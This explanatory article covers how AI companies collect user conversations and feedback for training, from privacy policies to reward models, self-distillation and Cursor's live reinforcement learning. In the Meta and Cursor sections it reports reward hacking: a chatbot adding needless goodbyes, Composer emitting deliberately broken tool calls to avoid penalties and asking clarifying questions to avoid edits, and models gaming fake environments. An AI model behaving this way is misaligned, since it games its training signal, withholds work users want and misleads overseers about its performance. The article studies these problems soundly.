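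OpenAI does this filtering with a model called Privacy Filter. According to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI warns in its documentation that the filter can miss uncommon identifiers and can remove too little when it has limited context. Any filter would struggle with a sentence like "I'm the only vet on the island," which contains no name or address but could identify someone immediately. Above the prompt, reviewers also see a summary of the user's "memories," which sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for before and where they may live.

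404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. OpenAI didn't answer before publication but later pointed to a help page. In its current consumer guidance, OpenAI states that authorised staff and service providers may access content to investigate abuse or security incidents, provide support, handle legal matters and, unless the user has opted out, improve models. It logs all such access. It also asks people not to enter sensitive information that they wouldn't want anyone to review, though few are likely to read this request before discussing something personal.

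Other companies give similar assurances with similar gaps. Google disconnects chats from users' accounts before it sends them to service providers, but it keeps reviewed chats for up to three years even if the user deletes the originals. A Meta spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company has strict rules on access to personal data and limits what contractors see. However, contractors may access certain personal information for projects on personalising its AI.

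In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that an organisation must tell people who will receive their data at the time it collects the data. This duty applies if the organisation can identify those people, even if the recipient cannot. Constantin concludes that OpenAI should have told ChatGPT users this from the start, even if no contractor could work out who had written a prompt. That reading seems sound, but the case was between two EU bodies, and it leaves open whether a help page is enough to inform users.

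Well before the report on Project Lily, Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million, including €9 million for processing personal data without an adequate legal basis. It also ordered a six-month public information campaign on Italian television and radio. OpenAI said it would appeal. The decision doesn't settle whether the kind of review done in Project Lily is lawful.

### Whose conversations may be used for training

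The rules for consumers differ sharply from those for businesses. The consumer rules in the table come from OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, Google's privacy notice and a statement by Meta about its training data. The business rules come from the same OpenAI document, the commercial version of the Anthropic document, Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* and Meta's *Llama API Data Commitments*.

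| Company | Consumer accounts | Business accounts and API |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May train on chats by default (Free, Plus and Pro) | No training by default |
| Anthropic | May train on chats if the user's setting allows it | No training by default |
| Google | May train on chats while the "Keep Activity" setting is on | Does not use paid Gemini API traffic to improve products |
| Meta | Trains on people's interactions with its AI features | Does not train on Llama API traffic |

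Anthropic was the exception until 2025, training on consumer chats only if users had explicitly agreed. It then began asking new users to choose at signup and existing users to choose in a pop-up window. Anthropic presents the change as giving users a choice, and says existing users had to make a selection to keep using Claude after 8 October 2025. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) describes it as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because the revised policy allows training unless the user disables the setting. Both descriptions are fair, since users had to choose, but those who clicked through without changing anything may not have made a deliberate choice.

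If a user later opts out by turning the setting off, Anthropic stops using their stored chats in future training runs, but the chats remain part of any run already started and any model already trained.

The setting also has exceptions in all these companies' products. OpenAI may still train on sessions in Daybreak, a restricted-access programme for sensitive cybersecurity work. Anthropic may use chats that its safety systems flag, including to train models for its safeguards team. Google's settings don't control its use of chats to create anonymised data for improving its services. Meta has offered a form for objecting to training on people's public posts and their interactions with its AI, according to a copy of the form.

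The most important exception for feedback is the thumbs button. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on an entire conversation if a user who has opted out rates an answer in it. When a user rates an answer, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years. At Google, feedback from a user who has turned off Keep Activity includes the last 24 hours of their chats, with any uploaded files and data from connected apps in those chats. Privacy-minded users therefore have a good reason never to press the button, which adds another selection bias to the ratings.

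Protecting privacy can also make the signals harder to interpret. Anthropic removes the user's ID from feedback and doesn't combine the feedback with the user's other conversations, so it is harder to find out whether people who gave a thumbs-up later changed their minds.

Facebook can also use people's interactions with Meta's AI to personalise advertising, under a December 2025 policy described in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025). Naidu notes that researchers have raised concerns about manipulation and users' lack of control. Google says it doesn't use Gemini chats to show ads, and OpenAI says it doesn't share conversations with advertisers.

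### The missing professional work

AI companies exclude most business data from training by default, so the conversations they can train on are a poor sample of how people use their models. Suppose, for illustration, that a lab receives 600 requests from consumers and 400 from businesses. If 70% of the consumer requests are unrelated to work, as in OpenAI's 2025 study, and all the business requests are for work, then work accounts for 580 of the 1,000 requests, or 58%. If the lab trains only on the consumer requests, work accounts for 30% of the requests it trains on.

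The requests missing from the training data probably include much of the most valuable work, such as a bank checking its accounts or a hospital summarising patients' records. OpenAI excludes its healthcare, business and education workspaces by default. Software is a partial exception, because a freelance programmer's coding sessions on a personal account can reach the training data when a large company's don't. So labs probably learn more from real use about programming than about law or finance.

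Even when a lab is allowed to use a conversation, the record can lack the material that made the task difficult. Anthropic doesn't include raw content from connected services such as Google Drive in its training data unless the user copies it into the chat. The data may then contain a question about a spreadsheet and Claude's answer, but not the spreadsheet, so nobody can check whether the answer was right. OpenAI's Codex has a separate setting for whether the company may train on additional context from the user's programming environment.

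The protection for API traffic doesn't extend to every commercial use. A business user who presses Anthropic's thumbs button allows Anthropic to train on that conversation, although the owner of a Team or Enterprise plan can disable the button for everyone. Anthropic says companies can also share more data by joining its Development Partner Program. Meta may improve its models with messages that customers send to a business through Meta's AI.

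OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* describes an offer of free daily tokens to eligible API customers who share their traffic. The limit is 250,000 or 1 million tokens a day on larger models, depending on the customer's usage tier, and ten times as much on smaller ones. Customers who share their evaluations can also run up to seven a week for free. Those evaluations may be more useful to OpenAI than the traffic, because they contain the customer's own standard for a good answer.

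This also creates a biased sample. Enterprise customers can't share their inputs and outputs through this setting, and a law firm is unlikely to share its clients' documents to save a few dollars a day. The offer is more likely to attract small developers with little confidential data. To cover professional work, labs still have to pay experts to create tasks, as OpenAI did for GDPval and GPT-6 Astra.

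## Turning user feedback into training

The usual way to train on user feedback is to turn it into a score for reinforcement learning. Newer methods use more of what users provide, such as the wording of a complaint or the code a programmer ended up keeping.

### From choices to scores

A reward model gives each answer a single number, r. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, after a person has picked the better one. The Bradley-Terry formula, a standard way to rank things from paired comparisons, turns two scores into the probability of a choice:

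P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Only the difference between the scores matters. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance. The training loss for one pair is

loss = −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

and the program lowers the average over all pairs. Suppose the reward model currently gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the formula predicts that people will prefer A 69% of the time. If the person did choose A, the loss is 0.37. If the person chose B, it is 1.17. Training raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the other's, with a force equal to the probability that the model had given to the wrong choice. That is 0.31 if the person chose A and 0.69 if the person chose B, so a surprising choice changes the model more than twice as much.

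A heart or a thumbs-up applies to one answer, so there is no pair to compare. The lab can instead train a classifier to estimate the probability p that an answer will get the reaction. The loss is −log p if the answer got the reaction and −log(1 − p) if it didn't.

Reinforcement learning then pushes the main model towards answers with high scores. This is risky because the reward model has learned from a limited range of answers, and its scores for very different ones may be wrong. Labs therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

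adjusted reward = r − β × log(p_new / p_start)

Here p_new is the probability that the model now gives to the answer, p_start is the probability that the starting model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the new model's answers, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The best trade-off between reward and penalty has a simple form:

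p_new is proportional to p_start × exp(r / β)

In an invented example, the starting model gives a plain answer 90% of the time and a cheerful one 10% of the time. The plain answer gets a reward of 1 and the cheerful one gets 2. With the penalty weight β at 1, training raises the cheerful answer's share to 23%. With β at 0.25 the share rises to 86%, and with no penalty it would reach 100%. A weak penalty therefore lets a small preference determine most of the model's behaviour.

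Solving the same equation for r shows that the reward equals β × log(p_new / p_start), plus a term that is the same for every answer to a given prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, so a lab can train the main model directly on the pairs. This method, called direct preference optimisation (DPO), needs no separate reward model.

### Meta's Love reactions

Meta AI users can press and hold an answer to leave a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) describes in detail how Meta turned these hearts into a reward for training a chatbot.

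They chose hearts after checking which first-day reactions went with people coming back. Users whose reactions included a 10-percentage-point larger share of hearts had 8% higher odds of still being active 8 to 14 days later. The same increase in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. These differences are small, since 8% higher odds would raise a 50% chance of staying to 52%. They are also only correlations, and people who already like a chatbot may both leave hearts and return.

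Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so the team assembled a million examples in which 10% had one. It then trained a classifier, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, to predict whether an answer would get a heart. Answers without a heart counted as negative examples, although most satisfied users never leave a reaction.

The resulting reward model, P[Love], sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because people rarely send hearts when the chatbot refuses a request. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the team relied on a separate safety reward to counteract the low scores. P[Love] was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

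P[Love] nevertheless predicted hearts well. The researchers used it to score ten versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts, then compared the average scores with results from A/B tests. The correlation was 0.95, so Meta could estimate before a release whether a new version would get fewer hearts. But Meta had not trained those ten versions to raise the score. A model trained on P[Love] can learn to raise it in ways users don't like, which may make the forecast less reliable.

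For the main experiment, Meta trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Alongside P[Love], it used a helpfulness reward model, trained on expert annotators' choices with the Bradley-Terry loss, and a safety reward model. Each reward model had its own set of prompts and a weight that determined how much it counted. The model wrote four answers to each prompt, and Meta trained it on the highest-scoring one, with a KL penalty. Each training round took one to two days on 256 Nvidia H100 chips.

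Meta then randomly assigned users to the three versions. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Version | Weight on helpfulness / safety / Love | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.7 / 0.3 / 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.7 / 0.3 / 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.7 / 0.3 / 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million answers to 1,097 with the moderate version and 1,280 with the aggressive one. The reported 95% intervals correspond to increases of roughly 1% to 19% for the moderate version and 19% to 37% for the aggressive one. These intervals treat every prompt as independent, but Meta assigned users, rather than individual prompts, to each version, and one enthusiastic user can leave many hearts. Intervals that accounted for this would probably be wider, so the moderate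 version's gain is in some doubt, while the aggressive version's gain is much more secure.

The new versions were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, though their answers were about as long as before. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Safety scores fell slightly in both versions.

The reward hacking arose because users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average answer to have a heart in the training data. Both new versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The aggressive version also sometimes said goodbye for no reason, and did so repeatedly when a user typed gibberish.

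Goodbyes can explain only a little of the 28% gain. The share of answers containing "bye" rose by about two percentage points, and if each were twice as likely to get a heart, total hearts would rise by about 2%. Most of the increase probably came from the warmer tone. Warmth is harder to control than a stock phrase because users sometimes need it.

Han and colleagues thought the moderate version struck the better balance. They suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer already scores well on helpfulness. Their live test counted hearts, so it can't show whether people got better help or came back more often. OpenAI also rewarded users' approval when it trained the April 2025 update that it later withdrew (see "When users prefer a worse answer").

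A lab could also try to learn from the many users who never react. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded paid crowd workers' mouse movements and used webcams to track their gaze as they read answers. Adding this data raised a reward model's accuracy from 55% to 64% at predicting which of two answers a person preferred. Mouse movements contributed more than gaze and would be more practical to collect, since few people would let a chatbot track their eyes. The participants were not using a real product for their own purposes.

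### Learning from the next message

A heart reaction shows only that a user liked a response, while a reply such as "I said YES or NO only" identifies what the model got wrong. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) train models on such replies without a reward model or human labels.

Their method relies on the fact that a model can often correct itself once it has seen a complaint. Call the conversation so far x, the model's answer y, and the user's next message o. The program goes through the answer and calculates the probability of each token twice, first with x alone and then with o added to the prompt. The training signal for token number i is the difference between the logarithms:

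A_i = log p(y_i | x, o, earlier tokens of y) − log p(y_i | x, earlier tokens of y)

Training makes the token more likely if A_i is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet, and the model answers "YES" but adds an explanation. With invented numbers, the user's complaint might raise the probability of "YES" from 0.80 to 0.90, giving a signal of +0.12, and lower the probability of the comma that starts the explanation from 0.60 to 0.06, giving −2.30. The update would therefore have little effect on the "YES" and discourage the explanation.

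The full objective compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens, not just the one the model wrote:

loss = sum over i of KL( p(next token | x, earlier tokens of y) ‖ p(next token | x, o, earlier tokens of y) )

The program treats the second distribution as a fixed target during each update, so the model learns to answer as if it had seen the complaint, even when it hasn't. This is called self-distillation because distillation normally means training one model to imitate another, and here the model imitates itself. Using A_i in an ordinary reinforcement-learning update gives the same result on average, and the experiments used this simpler version.

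The training data came from WildChat, the public collection of ChatGPT conversations. WildFeedback, a filtered subset, keeps about 3% of them, chosen because the user seemed dissatisfied, corrected something or asked for a revision. WildFeedback supplied 14,000 conversations with about 50,000 follow-up messages. The researchers also tried 14,000 random conversations. The table gives the scores of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights.

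| Test | Before | Filtered conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general answer quality) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (instructions a program can check) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2, mathematics and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard-v2, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are modest, but they came from raw conversations that nobody had labelled for training. Results on other models varied. A Qwen model with 4 billion weights went from 37.9 to 46.1 on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 points on mathematics and coding, while two Olmo 3 models mostly improved by a point or two at most. Fine-tuning the Qwen model directly on the logged answers lowered its AlpacaEval score to 18.9, so the benefit came from the users' follow-ups.

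When a follow-up has nothing to do with the answer, such as a question about multiplication, the two sets of probabilities are nearly the same, so the model hardly changes. This is useful because much of what people type next isn't feedback.

One weakness of the experiment is that older OpenAI models wrote the answers. The method is designed for on-policy data, meaning answers from the same version of the model being trained, because users then complain about mistakes that this model makes. A company with its own product would have such data, but Kleine Buening and colleagues had only the logs. They also did not test the trained models on live users.

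The researchers also adapted a model to one person's taste, using simulated users. After 50 interactions with a user who liked short, casual answers, the 4-billion-weight model beat its original version in over 85% of comparisons. When the simulated user's taste reversed after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted to the new taste. The same Qwen3-8B model played the user and judged the answers, so this result is weak evidence of how real people would react. The researchers acknowledge that fast adaptation is also a risk, because the method can't distinguish an honest correction from an attempt to push the model into bad behaviour.

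### Learning from the code people keep

Besides complaining, users sometimes produce the right answer themselves. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used such answers in CodeBuddy, a Tencent coding assistant that suggests code as people type. More than 10,000 developers at Tencent Cloud used it every day, making an average of 273 requests each.

When CodeBuddy makes a suggestion, Echo records the code just before and just after the cursor as markers. The programmer may accept the suggestion, change it or ignore it. Once the programmer moves to another file or alters one of the markers, Echo takes the code now between them as the final version.

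That code is often much longer than a useful suggestion would have been, so a second language model cuts it down to the part that the programmer needed at the time. Other checks remove broken code, passwords and personal data. The rest becomes material for ordinary supervised fine-tuning:

loss = −Σ log p(token of the final code | code before the cursor, code after it, earlier tokens)

In some examples the correct output is empty, which teaches the model when not to interrupt. With 50,000 examples, the best mix had one empty example for every ten with code. A larger share of empty examples made the model withhold suggestions too often.

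Over five months, the share of suggestions that Tencent Cloud's developers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. For users outside the company, acceptance was 25.0% with the older model and 37.6% with the one trained by Echo. The outside users' results help show whether the model learned only the habits of Tencent's own developers, who supplied the training data.

The evidence comes from real users of a live product, but it is weaker than evidence from a randomised test. The five-month figures show a trend over a period when the team kept changing its methods, and changes in the product or its users may account for some of it. Dong and colleagues don't report random assignment for the comparison among outside users either.

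Acceptance can also rise because an assistant makes fewer or safer suggestions. In the internal trial, acceptance rose by a relative 39%, but AI-written code rose only from 35.2% to 38.3% of all code. If the number and length of suggestions had stayed the same, that share should have risen well above 40%, so the model was probably suggesting less code, and at better times. That is still an improvement for people who find bad suggestions distracting, but a smaller one than the 39% figure implies.

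Scores on a private Python test kept rising, though unevenly, as the data grew from 30,000 to 200,000 examples. But if a programmer in a hurry leaves a crude fix, Echo learns it as the right answer. Cursor instead turns programmers' reactions into rewards (see "Retraining a live coding model every few hours").

### Choosing which feedback to learn from

Much feedback shouldn't change how a model responds to everyone. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, a lab shouldn't train the model to make every pasta recipe vegan. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) used a model to classify real complaints and corrections, and found that only 47.9% would apply to anyone asking the same question.

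The researchers then tested whether the remaining feedback was useful. Models revised flawed answers with or without the feedback, and another model checked whether the problem was gone. On real conversations, feedback raised the success rate from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. This test changed no weights, and the comparison somewhat favours feedback, because only the models given feedback saw the complaint they were supposed to address. The automatic checker also agreed poorly with people on these conversations. In a cleaner experiment, the researchers planted known errors in good answers, and the small model fixed 77.9% of them with feedback and 42.7% without it.

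AI judges often missed these improvements. In real conversations where only the revision made with feedback fixed the problem, a strong model acting as judge preferred that revision 34% of the time when the large model wrote it and 54% of the time when the small model did. Judges did worse on problems that the large model couldn't fix without help. Labs often use AI judges to decide whether a new training method works, so they could reject useful feedback because their judge misses the same problems as the model they are trying to improve.

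A message can also mix several kinds of feedback. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) split each message into separate points and use a model to label them. A "Fix" is a point that every fully correct answer to the original request must satisfy. A "Spec" is a reasonable preference that a correct answer could ignore. A "Null" point is unclear, contradictory or a new request. Suppose someone asks for a summary under 100 words, gets 150, and replies, "Too long. Use a cooking analogy, and write me a poem too." The length is a Fix, the analogy is a Spec and the poem is Null.

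Their system, SLIFT, trains two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights attached to a model whose own weights stay fixed. One learns the Fixes through self-distillation, with a KL penalty that keeps the model's behaviour close to the original. The other takes the finished answer and either leaves it alone or suggests one of the optional refinements it learned from Specs.

Li and colleagues trained on 15,000 real examples from WildFB, another dataset drawn from WildChat. They also ran Kleine Buening and colleagues' self-distillation method on the same data. The scores below are for Qwen3-8B.

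| Training | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.6 | 44.5 | 62.3 |
| Self-distillation on whole messages | 79.8 | 41.8 | 60.5 |
| SLIFT | 86.4 | 47.7 | 62.2 |
| SLIFT, never taught to leave an answer alone | 72.2 | 46.4 | 59.5 |

The last row shows how much damage optional preferences can do. Without examples of when to leave an answer alone, the second adapter made changes that violated instructions the original answer had followed.

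The second row conflicts with the earlier study, in which self-distillation improved the same model even on random WildChat conversations. Li and colleagues used the original learning rate but trained only an adapter, on a different selection of conversations. The untrained model's AlpacaEval score also differs between the studies, 44.5 against 49.3, so the test conditions weren't the same. Methods also tend to do worse as baselines in other papers than in the papers that introduce them. Self-distillation may be sensitive to these differences in training and testing, and until someone else repeats the comparison, it remains unclear whether it works on unsorted feedback.

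SLIFT did better with simulated users, raising Qwen3-8B's average score from 49.2 to 55.9 on MemoryBench, a benchmark in which a language model plays the user. The simulated feedback was much easier to learn from. An AI judge rated the feedback as relevant, specific and usable in 97.0% of the training tasks, compared with 50.4% in the real conversations. A method that has worked only with simulated users has therefore been tested on a much easier problem than a chatbot company would face.

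Even after sorting, feedback that differs from what a model predicts may contain knowledge the model lacks or may be wrong, and the model can't reliably distinguish the two. Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs*, try to limit the damage from wrong feedback by having the model first predict what good feedback would require. If the real feedback is close to the prediction, they use it to train an adapter that answers directly. If it is far off, they use it to train a separate critic that suggests changes to the base model's draft.

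### When learning makes a model worse

Most of these studies measure one or two rounds of training, but a product that keeps learning from its users could repeat a mistake every night and then train on the results. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested this with Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights. The models did 30 tasks a day and trained an adapter at night on the attempts that seemed to have gone well. The study covers 127 runs of up to a year, all with simulated users.

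In most runs the model shopped in WebShop, a simulated online store, and started with a score of about 13 out of 100. When it trained only on purchases that actually matched the request, it reached about 63 within two weeks. When it judged its own work, it rose to 55 in the first week and fell to 27 in the second. Showing the model the user's reaction before it judged itself didn't help. Over a year, runs of this kind peaked at 52 and ended at 5.

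Kongsilp then used a separate model to score the assistant's attempts from users' reactions. One version of this model treated politeness as a sign of success. When a shopper for whom the assistant had bought nothing wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left, it gave the attempt full marks. Three of five runs trained on one to three failures scored this way on the first night, and all three collapsed to scores between 0 and 3.

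A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict at all. It counted users giving up or complaining politely as success 1.0% of the time, down from 15.8%. With this version, four of five runs stayed near the best possible result for two weeks. By day 60, those four runs' results had fallen to between 9 and 22, even though at least 90% of their training examples were real successes. They had only about two examples a day, compared with about 20 for the runs that used the true outcome. Kongsilp doesn't know whether this scarcity caused the decline.

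Careful reading helps even less when users can't see what happened. In a customer-service test, the simulated customers couldn't look at the company's database, so they sincerely thanked the assistant for changes it had made wrongly or hadn't made at all. The reader understood them correctly, yet 80% of the conversations it chose for training were failures. After training on them, the larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4%. Training only on real successes also lowered the rate, to 13%, perhaps because about three quarters of those successes came from airline tasks and the model got worse at other tasks.

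Across 97 of the shopping runs, those with a higher share of failures in their training examples tended to have lower final scores (rank correlation −0.81). This is partly circular, as Kongsilp points out, because a model that has already collapsed produces mostly failures. The first night is better evidence because all the runs started at about the same level. Of 20 runs that used a separate reader, seven trained on a failure that night, and six of those seven ended between 0 and 3. Only one of the other 13 ended below 28, and it had never accepted anything to train on.

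A large chatbot probably wouldn't collapse like this. In WebShop, the small model mostly just learned to complete a purchase, and "collapse" meant that it stopped buying. Companies also have far more data and can test a new version before releasing it. But in any product, users often express thanks without noticing a mistake, so a lab has better reason to trust a reaction when the user could check the result, for instance by running the code.

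### Live products and stored conversations

Stored conversations can show that a training method raises benchmark scores, but not how people would respond to the new model, because the users in the logs were reacting to an older one. Apart from Cursor's work, only two of the methods here have results from a live product.

| Method | Users | Tested in a live product? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
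| Reward from hearts (Han and colleagues) | Real | Yes, Meta AI | Randomised A/B test |
| Final code (Dong and colleagues) | Real | Yes, CodeBuddy | Five-month trend and a comparison among outside users |
| Self-distillation (Kleine Buening and colleagues) | Real in public logs, simulated for personal taste | No | Benchmarks |
| Sorted feedback (Li and colleagues) | Real in public logs, and simulated | No | Benchmarks |
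| Mouse and gaze traces (Chang and colleagues) | Paid crowd workers | No | Predicted preferences and ratings of answers |
| Nightly training (Kongsilp) | Simulated | No | New tasks with known outcomes |

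## Retraining a live coding model every few hours

Cursor's training loop is the best-documented case of a company changing a model's weights within hours of its users' reactions. Cursor built Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on Moonshot's open model, Kimi K2.5, so the loop shows post-training rather than a lab's whole pipeline. Cursor confirmed Composer 2's origin in March 2026, after users noticed references to Kimi. A company vice president said the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). The rest went into Cursor's own training, first further pretraining, mostly on code, and then reinforcement learning.

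### Cursor Tab

Cursor first used live reinforcement learning on Tab, a small, fast model that predicts a programmer's next change. Whenever the programmer types or moves the cursor, Tab can show a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. The model handled over 400 million requests a day in September 2025, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain.

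The hard part was knowing when to show nothing, because a programmer's next step often can't be predicted from the code, and a wrong suggestion is distracting. One solution is to filter suggestions with a separate model. In 2022, an outside programmer found that GitHub Copilot did this with a small statistical model. The model had 11 inputs, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot showed nothing if the model's score was below 15%. Cursor instead trained Tab itself to suggest nothing when a suggestion was likely to be wrong.

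In Cursor's simplified example, Tab gets a reward of 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if it shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

so a suggestion is worth showing only if p is above 25%. At 40% it earns 0.15 on average, and at 10% it loses 0.15. Tab's real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether Tab can jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more, so its real threshold may differ.

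Nobody tells Tab what p is. It learns by a policy gradient method, where "policy" means the model seen as a rule that gives each possible action a probability. The update to the weights is

update = average of (reward × gradient of log p(action | situation))

The gradient is the direction in which to move the weights to make that action more likely, and a negative reward reverses it.

Suppose a single weight determines, through a logistic curve, the fraction q of the time that Tab shows a suggestion in one kind of situation. If users accept a fraction p of those suggestions, the average update to the weight is q × (1 − q) × (p − 0.25). With q at 0.5, that is +0.0375 if users accept 40% of the suggestions and −0.0375 if they accept 10%.

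### Why the data must be fresh

The formula works only if the actions come from the model being trained. Once an update changes the weights, the existing logs contain the previous version's actions.

In the example, suppose that users accept only 10% of a certain kind of suggestion, and that training has cut its frequency from 50% to 2%. With fresh data, the update is −0.003, because the model now rarely makes these suggestions. The old logs still contain just as many rejections, so they give an update of −0.074, 25 times as strong. Tab uses the same weights in many situations, so an overly strong update can also suppress good suggestions. The old logs also contain no examples of the model's new mistakes.

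Developers can correct for this by multiplying each logged action's effect by its new probability divided by its old one, here 0.02/0.5. But when an action has become much more common, a few old examples get very large multipliers, which makes the result noisy. Cursor avoids most of the problem by releasing new versions quickly. For Tab, releasing a checkpoint and collecting data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

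The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same number of requests, users therefore accepted almost exactly as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). If they had previously accepted 30 out of every 100 suggestions, rejections would have fallen from 70 to about 49. Much as with Tencent's CodeBuddy, the benefit was fewer interruptions rather than more useful code.

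The number of rejections also depends on how rejection is defined. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of the Tab loop that counts a suggestion as rejected if the user doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds or makes another edit first. A programmer who reads a suggestion and then types the same thing by hand would count as rejecting it.

### Simulated and real users

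Composer does longer jobs than Tab, reading files, running commands and editing code over many steps. Most of its reinforcement learning happens in simulated sessions, which Cursor tries to make realistic by giving each one a virtual machine and a copy of the company's live software. But Jackson and colleagues explain in their March 2026 account of Composer's live training that the user is much harder to simulate than the computer.

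Research on simulated users supports this. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language models playing the user with 451 real people on a benchmark of customer-service tasks. Agents succeeded more often with the simulated users, whose feedback was uniformly positive, while real people expressed dissatisfaction. The benchmark's automatic reward was also unrelated to the quality people perceived. Naous and colleagues, whose work is described in the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), trained simulators on real conversations, and assistants appeared to perform substantially worse with these more realistic users. Programmers may differ from customers asking about an order, but a simulated programmer who is too easily satisfied would also make a coding model appear better than it is.

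The model may also behave differently in a simulation. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, said in the Sequoia Capital podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that models can sometimes detect a fake environment and try tricks there to get a better reward.

### The five-hour cycle

Cursor serves a checkpoint to users who have chosen Auto, the setting that lets Cursor select the model. It collects billions of tokens from their sessions and turns their reactions into rewards, which it uses to adjust all the model's weights. Before releasing the new checkpoint, Cursor runs its evaluations, including CursorBench, to check that nothing has become significantly worse. If the results are good, it deploys the checkpoint and repeats the process. Each cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the data comes from the version being trained. The rewards are still noisy, and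 each update needs a large batch of sessions.

In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest: if 80% of edits had previously survived and the change is relative, 81.8% now would. Cursor gives no sample sizes or margins of error. Part of Composer's reward comes from its edits, so their survival may be close to what Cursor trained the model to improve and isn't fully independent evidence of better work. Lower latency doesn't show that the code is better either, since a model can respond sooner by doing less.

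The results may not come from a model built on Kimi. Composer 1.5 used the same pretrained model as the first Composer, according to *Introducing Composer 1.5*, Plushcap's summary of Cursor's announcement. The software developer Simon Willison noted in October 2025 that a Cursor researcher had avoided questions about what that pretrained model was.

Live training can't replace simulated training, in which a model can try the same task many times. If 12 of 16 attempts succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average reward is 0.75, so the program can credit each success with +0.25 and each failure with −0.75. The average shows that the task was fairly easy and that the failures were bad attempts. A real user's request produces only one attempt, so a failure may mean that the model did badly or that the task was very hard.

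The live loop also leaves processors idle while it waits for users. A model has to be good before it can learn this way, because people won't keep using a bad one. Cursor therefore teaches the model reasoning and tool use in simulation first. Live training is "the cherry on top", according to Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, which helped Cursor with the computing.

### Two ways Composer cheated

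The first case of reward hacking involved tool calls, which Composer has to write in the correct format to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls, so Composer learned to avoid a negative reward by producing a broken call on tasks where it was likely to fail.

Suppose, for illustration, that success scores +1, failure scores −1, and Composer has a 20% chance of completing a task. A real attempt scores −0.6 on average, while a broken call has no effect on training because Cursor discards it. Training therefore makes real attempts less likely, and since the probabilities of all actions add up to one, broken calls become more likely. Cursor fixed this by keeping broken calls and counting them as failures. A broken call would then score −1, which is lower than the −0.6 average for a real attempt.

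Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Tab's reward deliberately includes a similar incentive, since showing nothing earns zero and is often the right choice. But someone who asks an agent to fix a bug usually wants an edit. Cursor says a quirk in the reward function kept the incentive from ever reversing, so Composer would have edited less and less without intervention. Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise Composer's behaviour.

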